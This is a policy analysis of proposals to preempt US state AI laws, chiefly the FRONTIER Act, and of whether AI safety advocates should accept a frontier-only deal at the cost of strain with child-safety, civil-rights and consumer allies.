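Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, would leave children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This division closely resembles frontier-only preemption, and it comes from a legislator who has fought broad preemption. But his own bill, HB 286, dealt partly with frontier safety, and he intends to bring it back. The most likely explanation is that he thinks states should cover catastrophic risk until Congress does. He criticised the June draft's three-year preemption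 clause, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". The July bill's preemption had no end date, so his objection applied to it even more strongly.

A federal floor would replace HB 286's 15-day deadline for incident reports with a 72-hour one, but its right for whistleblowers to sue would probably stand. But a floor could not have protected the bill from political pressure. The White House had told a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). HB 286 had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. Despite the bill's failure, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary in June by 69.5% to 30.5%.

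Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, wanted Congress to find the strongest protections that states had enacted and match them in federal law. Ordinary conflict preemption could then resolve any direct contradictions. Unlike under Trahan's floor, a court would look only for conflicts and would not have to rank the laws. Congress would also have to do more under Butler's approach, because a federal law that matched the strongest state rules would need to include Illinois-style publication and protection for whistleblowers from the start.

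Matt Schruers, speaking for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the real question was whether the country had a harmonised approach. His best example was a company that must verify users' ages in one state but in another may not collect or keep the information needed to do so. That conflict is real, but it comes from online-safety and privacy laws, which neither version of the FRONTIER Act would harmonise. His other main concern, the cost to small businesses, also has little to do with laws that put their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

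CCIA's economic case has the same limitation. Its chief economist estimated in 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is no reason to expect large savings from displacing three similar frontier laws.

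Fiefia was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and Butler did not expect the president to sign one in that time. Schruers expected some movement but doubted that it would amount to a comprehensive law.

### What a floor takes out of the bargain

For the states, a floor removes most of the drawbacks of a federal law. They could keep their stronger rules and add new ones if other dangers emerged or the federal standard fell behind the technology. The lack of a sunset would matter much less, because states would not have to wait for Congress. Brad Carson of ARI complained in June that the draft turned a floor into a ceiling. The rewrite addresses that complaint, but it does not meet the attorneys general's demand for no preemption at all. Still, a state loses little when a stricter federal rule replaces its weaker one, as long as its attorney general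 can enforce the federal rule. Enforcement may therefore become the larger issue, since the attorneys general asked for "full authority" and the July bill gave them much less.

The rewrite would appeal less to the industry. In July, frontier developers would have accepted federal duties in return for freedom from state rules on the same subjects. Under the rewrite, they would take on federal duties, possibly heavier ones, and Illinois could still audit them, as could the next state to go further. A company that wanted a single set of rules would have little reason to lobby Republicans for this bill. Without that lobbying, Trahan would struggle to win over four Republican senators, let alone get the president's signature.

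Developers might still want other parts of the bill, such as its limits on the government's power to restrict a dangerous model. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the July version, which would let a developer facing an emergency order ask for a quick hearing where the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order. After Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 in June, that protection could matter a lot to a company, if the rewrite keeps it.

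A strong federal floor could also produce more uniformity than the industry expects. If Congress met the tests that Illinois and California already set for deferring to federal rules, companies might follow nearly the same rules in both states. But this would depend on the states' consent, which either state could withdraw if the federal rules weakened.

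## What a frontier-only deal would cost safety advocates among their allies

AI safety advocates and harms-focused groups had a shared reason to fight the early preemption proposals, which threatened both groups' laws. A frontier-only law would threaten only the safety advocates' laws. The table shows how the six proposals would affect one state law from each class: California's SB 53 on catastrophic risk, its SB 243 on companion chatbots, its AB 2013 on training data, and Colorado's law on automated decisions. Trading preemption for a children's law has two rows because the House and the White House pursued different versions.

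| Proposal | SB 53 | SB 243 | AB 2013 | Colorado's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium (House text) | Displaced | Displaced | Displaced | Displaced |
| Defense bill provision and Executive Order 14365 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Trade for a children's law: House KIDS Act | Spared | Unclear | Spared | Spared |
| Trade for a children's law: White House package | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
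| Great American AI Act draft | Displaced | Unclear | Displaced | Displaced |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Unclear | Spared | Spared | Spared |
| November rewrite | Displaced in part | Spared | Spared | Spared |

Entries are marked "unclear" for different reasons. Nobody published the defense bill provision, and an executive order can't preempt state law by itself. The White House package might have blocked state AI laws for three years or displaced only conflicting ones. The July bill's sponsors meant to displace SB 53, but whether the text does so depends on the word "new", which it doesn't define. The November entries assume that the federal floor covers the same three subjects as the July bill, but Trahan hasn't yet published the text, so this is unconfirmed.

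The House moratorium threatened state laws that each group supported. The Leadership Conference, a civil-rights coalition, warned senators in a letter with more than 50 signatures that laws like Colorado's would become unenforceable. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) warned that the moratorium would block frontier laws such as New York's RAISE Act, and also examined its effects on children's online safety, consumer protection and government use of AI. The FRONTIER Act was the first proposal to offer safety advocates a federal standard on catastrophic risk without endangering an ally's law; none of the four proposals before July 2026 had done so.

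### Why some critics softened in July

Several critics of the June draft warmed to the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. The narrower preemption is the most obvious reason, but the bill's new emergency powers over dangerous models, its revised audit system, and a frightening incident just before it appeared may also have contributed.

The June draft helps separate these causes. It already had Democratic sponsors and federal audits that went beyond anything in California's law, yet more than 130 groups and 203 state legislators protested against it. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counts 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among the legislators. Bipartisan sponsorship and serious federal duties therefore did not prevent opposition while the preemption stayed broad. The same six House members backed both texts, so a change of sponsors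 can't explain the shift in July. Trahan's possible break with Obernolte came only in November.

The Hugging Face incident's influence is harder to rule out. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, OpenAI accepted responsibility on July 21, and the sponsors introduced their bill two days later. They had been revising the bill for seven weeks, so the incident probably had little influence on the text, but it could have made people more willing to support it.

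The favourable statements that Lori Trahan's office collected suggest that it did. Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now cited the incident as a reason for urgency, and Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment said federal evaluation looked especially useful "after the past few weeks". Nat Purser of AVERI credited both "the narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions". Of the ten statements, only AVERI's two mention preemption directly, and one of those asks for a further change to it. The narrower scope may have removed an objection for the others without being their main reason for praise.

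The nine organisations in the collection had also not signed the June coalition letter that Demand Progress organised, and neither had Public Knowledge, the consumer group that changed its position most. The collection therefore gives no evidence that any member of that coalition changed its mind. The Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog, said the sponsors claimed that the new wording should satisfy critics, but it did not say that the wording had done so.

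The incident also strengthened opposition to preemption. In September, 26 attorneys general cited it when they asked for federal oversight and full state authority. An event that could persuade a safety researcher to accept a federal bill could also make a state enforcer want to keep every power the state had.

### The case for accepting

Charlie Bullock makes the most direct case for a narrow deal, which he calls "one-to-one preemption". Congress would replace state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports with strong federal rules on the same subjects. He considers this a "very reasonable compromise". He also thinks a broader deal is bad politics, because it asks child-safety groups and their supporters to give up laws in exchange for a bill that does nothing for children. On this view, a narrow deal that leaves those allies' laws in place is both fairer and easier to pass.

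He wants a federal law mainly because only the federal government has the money, expertise and constitutional position to carry out the demanding regulation the country may need if AI has extremely serious national-security consequences. He argues that this could happen within ten years, and possibly within two. Officials can't acquire the expertise in a few months, so they need to start early. Safety advocates could regret keeping strong state laws if doing so delays a capable federal regulator.

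This argument supports federal regulation more clearly than it supports preemption. Demand Progress's coalition replied in June that Congress could pass the useful parts of the draft "on their own merits, whenever it likes". Congress could legally do so, but Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and a bill without it might not have had a Republican sponsor. The value of conceding preemption depends on how many votes it wins, and a frontier-only clause may win few, since most technology companies want relief from other state laws.

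In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, written before the midterms, Anton Leicht expects voters to care increasingly about jobs and child safety and much less about frontier risk. He predicts that groups working on the popular subjects will gain influence, while safety groups will become junior partners. He writes that the partners could easily unite against a moratorium "because it preempts everyone's favorite idea", but he expects them to find it harder to agree on what Congress should pass.

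Suppose a large child-safety bill includes a section on frontier audits, and a senator whose vote the sponsors need objects to the audits. Leicht doubts that parents' groups would risk their bill to save the audits. He therefore thinks that loyalty to the alliance will win safety advocates very little, and that they should bargain while they still have influence.

Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, began with $100 million. Leicht expects it to attack safety groups before groups with more popular causes. Parents' groups and unions might then decide that working with safety advocates attracts unwanted attention, and start holding planning calls without them. A deal could prevent this by giving the committee less reason to fight.

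Leicht's preferred deal, however, would also have preempted some state laws outside frontier safety. He was responding to Dean Ball, an AI policy writer whose proposal in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* combined transparency duties for frontier developers with limits on state law, and relied largely on ordinary injury suits to hold companies accountable. In exchange for preemption, Leicht wanted stronger frontier rules than Ball did, including at least light testing before release or regulation of the company as a whole. The FRONTIER Act required fewer concessions from harms-focused groups than Leicht's plan did and provided outside assessments of the largest companies, which probably explains why he liked it.

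Events since then have weakened Leicht's forecast. He saw no obvious way for frontier safety to become more prominent, and doubted that alarming incidents would be enough. But after the Hugging Face incident, a large group of attorneys general wrote to Congress about frontier safety, and House members from both parties formed a caucus on it. Leicht also expected the opportunity for frontier legislation to shrink after the midterms, but the leading House bill has become more generous to the states. His doubt that a partisan bill could pass the Senate and become law still looks sound.

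As the table shows, the main House proposals have so far become narrower. This weakens another argument for accepting a deal, which is that refusal may bring a broader bill. The KIDS Act narrowed too. Whitford (2026), in *US House child safety plan shows movement on preemption, ‘knowledge’*, reported that Republicans appeared to have made substantial concessions before the House vote. Anyone who predicts that the next offer will be worse has to explain why the previous ones improved, although refusal was only one cause. Anthropic's Mythos model, the July incident and an election also intervened.

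The industry has also been losing in the states. Broadband Breakfast reports that Connecticut's governor signed SB 5, a broad AI law, after the trade group CCIA asked him to veto it. According to Lau and colleagues, Anthropic has backed successively stronger state bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. If states keep passing stronger laws, companies may offer more for a national rule next year than they would now. But if advocates wait, a catastrophe could happen before anyone builds the federal regulator that Bullock wants.

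### The case against accepting

A narrow text can become broader before it passes. Obernolte told the Los Angeles Times that he hoped to package the FRONTIER Act with other legislation. A group that endorsed the bill in July could by December have found it attached to limits on state laws about hiring or chatbots. Leicht also suggests expanding a deal as needed to satisfy particular lawmakers. His observation about weak clauses also applies to the deal itself, because the sponsors may cut the audits late in the negotiations if the industry wants the preemption more than the audits.

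Safety advocates could protect themselves by making their support conditional on the text and withdrawing it if the text changes. The threat to withdraw would be credible only if the sponsors still needed them. Advocates would also have to be very clear in public about their conditions, because politicians tend to present qualified praise as support. Trahan's office, for example, put Encode's qualified comments under a headline saying that a coalition "lauds" the bill.

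A second objection is that accepting any preemption makes the next request harder to refuse. Obernolte gave critics some reason to worry when he told the Los Angeles Times that companies shouldn't face 50 sets of state requirements "for every single product that gets sold on a market". That reasoning applies to a companion chatbot at least as well as to a frontier model. Tech Oversight Project's *Preemption Poison Pills, Big Tech's Failing LGBTQ+ Safety Record* described a coalition that rejected the June draft's limits on the states "no matter what else is in the bill". Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, said nobody in Congress should be discussing preemption at all. People who hold that view would regard even the narrowest deal as a betrayal.

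Other allies have already accepted preemption on some terms. Blackburn wanted Congress to pass preemptive federal laws on children and privacy, and 40 attorneys general endorsed a children's bill that sets a federal minimum. Demand Progress's coalition did not rule out Congress replacing state laws one subject at a time with far stronger protections, and groups could also cite that condition to refuse the next request. Bullock (2025) likewise argued in *AI Federalism* that Congress could not settle the division of authority over AI "in a single stroke". A safety group could accept a frontier-only law on this principle and still oppose a bill on chatbots, if it had stated the principle before accepting.

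Another problem is the gap between losing state rules and gaining working federal ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this gap as the main danger in a proposed federal framework. It adds that experts have not agreed on how to measure risks such as loss of control of a model, and that the framework would leave officials to develop methods later with the companies they examine. Even an office that opened on time could therefore begin with poor tests, and delaying preemption until it opened would not improve them.

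The most important objection for the alliance is that safety advocates could lose supporters they will need later. Republican support is the clearest example. Nearly half of the legislators who signed the June letter were Republicans, and that letter defended state laws on child abuse material, discrimination and privacy. Only one Republican state attorney general signed the September letter, which focused on frontier safety. The election and the September letter's call for federal supervision may explain part of the difference, but it still suggests that many Republicans opposed preemption to protect other laws, and that safety advocates benefited from their votes without persuading them about catastrophic risk.

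For example, Tech Oversight Project quotes Florida governor Ron DeSantis calling federal preemption "not acceptable" and "a subsidy of Big Tech", and warning that it would stop states from acting against "predatory applications that target children". A frontier-only clause would leave state laws against those applications in place. DeSantis might dislike it on principle, but he would lose nothing he had asked to keep. Safety advocates may later need a Republican governor to call senators about another bill that covers every class of law, and he may be less willing to help because they settled separately.

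Leicht replies that keeping the alliance together doesn't by itself pass laws, and the alliance has produced no federal frontier law. It was most effective at stopping bills, as in the 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium. How much safety advocates should give up to preserve it depends on whether they expect to spend the next few years stopping bills or passing them. With Democrats in control of both houses from January, broad preemption is a smaller threat than it was, so a falling-out would do less harm for two years, though it could become more harmful again after that.

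### When each ally can settle alone

Child-safety groups can also be tempted to leave the alliance. In June 2026, the White House offered them a children's law in return for preemption, and some versions of that package would have displaced SB 53 along with the other state AI laws. Safety advocates who worry about betraying these groups therefore also have to consider what deal the groups might accept without them.

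A hypothetical broad bill would displace both SB 53 and SB 243. Its sponsors privately offer a safety group an exception for SB 53 and a parents' group an exception for SB 243. If both refuse, the bill fails. If either accepts, the bill passes, and only a group that accepted keeps its law. Each group values its own law at 10 points and its ally's help in future fights at 4, and the sponsors give any group that accepts a further benefit worth 2. Any acceptance ends the alliance. The safety group's results are as follows.

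| | Parents' group refuses | Parents' group accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety group refuses | 14 | 0 |
| Safety group accepts | 12 | 12 |

Both groups do best if they refuse together, which is worth 14 points to each. But a group that refuses alone loses its law and its ally, while a group that accepts gets 12 points whatever the other does. The safety group should refuse only if it thinks the parents' group is more than about 86% likely to refuse too, because 86% of 14 is roughly 12. The parents' group faces the same calculation, so both could accept even though they prefer the alliance, because neither is sure enough that the other will refuse.

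The numbers are invented, but they show why the quality of an exception matters. If each exception had only an even chance of surviving in court, accepting would be worth 7 points, and each group should refuse if it thought its ally more likely than not to refuse too. The groups faced a similar choice in 2025, when lawyers warned that the exception for children's laws might protect very little. Bad drafting made it easier for the groups to stay together then, so a carefully written exception would put more strain on the alliance.

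Civil-rights groups don't appear in this example because the sponsors made them no offer. If both of the other groups accepted, SB 53 and SB 243 would survive and Colorado's law would not. The December 2025 order followed roughly this pattern, promising an exception for child safety in future legislation but none for discrimination.

Under a frontier-only bill, by contrast, SB 243 stays in force whatever the safety group does. The safety group gives up its own state law for a federal one that it may prefer, and the parents' group loses only some help in later fights. Whether that counts as desertion depends largely on what the groups had promised each other. They could openly agree that neither will support a bill that displaces the other's laws, but that each may negotiate over its own. That would permit a frontier-only deal and rule out the separate exceptions in the example.

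Leicht recommends almost the opposite. He wants the early talks to stay private because safety advocates who show they are willing to negotiate will "pay a price within their coalition" if the talks fail. The groups with the closest ties to the alliance could express mild reservations in public while telling congressional offices that they weren't fighting the bill. This might help a deal survive its first weeks, but it would make discovery much more damaging, because allies would learn that the reservations had been for show. In the example, a group that suspects its ally of holding private talks has good reason to accept an offer before its ally does.

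Child-safety groups have mostly refused settlements so far. In June 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) rejected the Blackburn-Cruz compromise, even though it had worked with both senators for years on children's legislation. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Over 100 Child Protection Organizations Call on Congress* opposed the Parents Over Platforms Act, a federal app-store bill that Apple and Google had endorsed. One of the groups' objections was that the bill's preemption would prevent states from passing effective child-safety laws. Lau and colleagues report that in July 2026, parents who had lost children to online harms asked senators to advance the Kids Online Safety Act unchanged, including its protections for state law.

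Sponsors should be cautious about assuming that families will welcome any bill that includes a benefit for them, as a deal unrelated to preemption suggests. James Woods died by suicide at 17 after someone blackmailed him on Instagram with explicit images of himself. According to Lau and colleagues, the White House brokered a deal that let Meta and Google send less senior executives to a Senate hearing instead of their chief executives. In return, the administration backed a sentencing bill named after James. His parents condemned the deal and said the bill was "never intended to become a political bargaining chip".

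These refusals are weaker evidence of loyalty to safety advocates than they seem. In the disputes over preemption, the offer threatened child-safety laws, so the groups had their own reasons to refuse. Demand Progress' *So-Called "Kids Safety" Bill Guts State Safety Laws to Protect Big Tech* attacked the KIDS Act on the same grounds. *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026) called the bill "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" because it lacked a duty of care. Nobody has yet offered parents' groups a strong children's law in exchange for giving up only SB 53.

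### What the groups have done so far

The groups have cooperated openly since 2025. Common Sense Media led a campaign against the moratorium with Encode, the children's advocacy group Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance. In the announcement, Common Sense Media's chief executive complained that Congress had addressed neither the dangers of AI companions nor the need for basic guardrails on AI development. Safety advocates have also defended their allies' laws. The Future of Life Institute, best known for its work on catastrophic risk, accused the White House of breaking repeated promises not to obstruct state child-safety laws in its statement *Head of US Policy on the White House AI Legislative Recommendations*.

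However, in the June 2026 coalition letter, unions, parents' groups and consumer groups began their argument about AI development with the example of a company whose model helps someone build a biological weapon. They also defended the states' authority to act on catastrophic risks in future. The choice of example was partly tactical, because it showed how a ban on regulating development could block a rule about behaviour. But groups that considered frontier safety a distraction would probably have chosen a different one.

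Opposition to preemption has united even advocates who disagree about children's legislation. *Statement* (2025), by the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, said that bills like the Kids Online Safety Act had "unnecessarily divided advocates", but reported broad agreement against preemption among civil-society and parents' groups. A deal that settled the preemption question could therefore remove one of the few things these organisations agree on, even if nobody felt betrayed.

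So far, the visible strain is mainly among safety advocates. The Alliance for Secure AI signed the June letter, but Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Future of Life Institute did not. That may only be because nobody asked them or because they preferred their own wording. The groups differed more clearly over the July bill, which Encode, Secure AI Now and AVERI praised with reservations, while ARI complained that it would permanently tie the states' hands. These groups all worry about catastrophic risk, but they disagree about how much state authority to give up for a federal law.

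Trahan is the clearest example of someone who faced opposition for negotiating. In May, while she was still in talks with Obernolte, Tech Oversight Project (2026) published a letter against preemption that named a Massachusetts law on intimate deepfakes and a social media bill from the state's governor. After the draft appeared, Axios reported complaints from two Massachusetts legislators, Michael Moore and Tricia Farley-Bouvier, who were also worried about data centres. Trahan faced this opposition for sponsoring broad preemption, so it shows what might happen to a safety group that endorsed another draft like June's, but it is much weaker evidence about a frontier-only bill.

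Tech Oversight Project (2026) polled likely voters in May, 866 in Obernolte's district and 637 in Trahan's, with margins of error of 3.3% and 3.9%. Majorities in both districts opposed weakening state laws on chatbot safety and on catastrophic risk. In Trahan's district, nearly two-thirds said they would be less likely to support a candidate who backed removing chatbot protections. Tech Oversight was campaigning against the draft, and the results it reported are about weakening state laws. They don't show how voters would respond to trading SB 53 for a stronger federal law that left chatbot rules alone.

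The predicted damage to alliances is larger but less certain. Leicht warned that allies would exclude safety advocates, but wrote, "None of this is happening just yet". It is also a prediction that attorneys general or Republican governors would refuse to help in a later fight. These predictions are untested because no major safety group has helped to pass a frontier-only law.

Public Knowledge is the closest thing to a test of whether praising a frontier-only bill hurts a group's alliances. It opposed the June draft with other consumer groups, then praised July's FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues report that it also joined child-safety advocates in July on a letter supporting two bills on app store competition. The letter shows that a group can work with child-safety advocates on one subject while reaching its own view of frontier preemption. But the letter may have preceded the praise, so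 it doesn't prove that the praise had no consequences.
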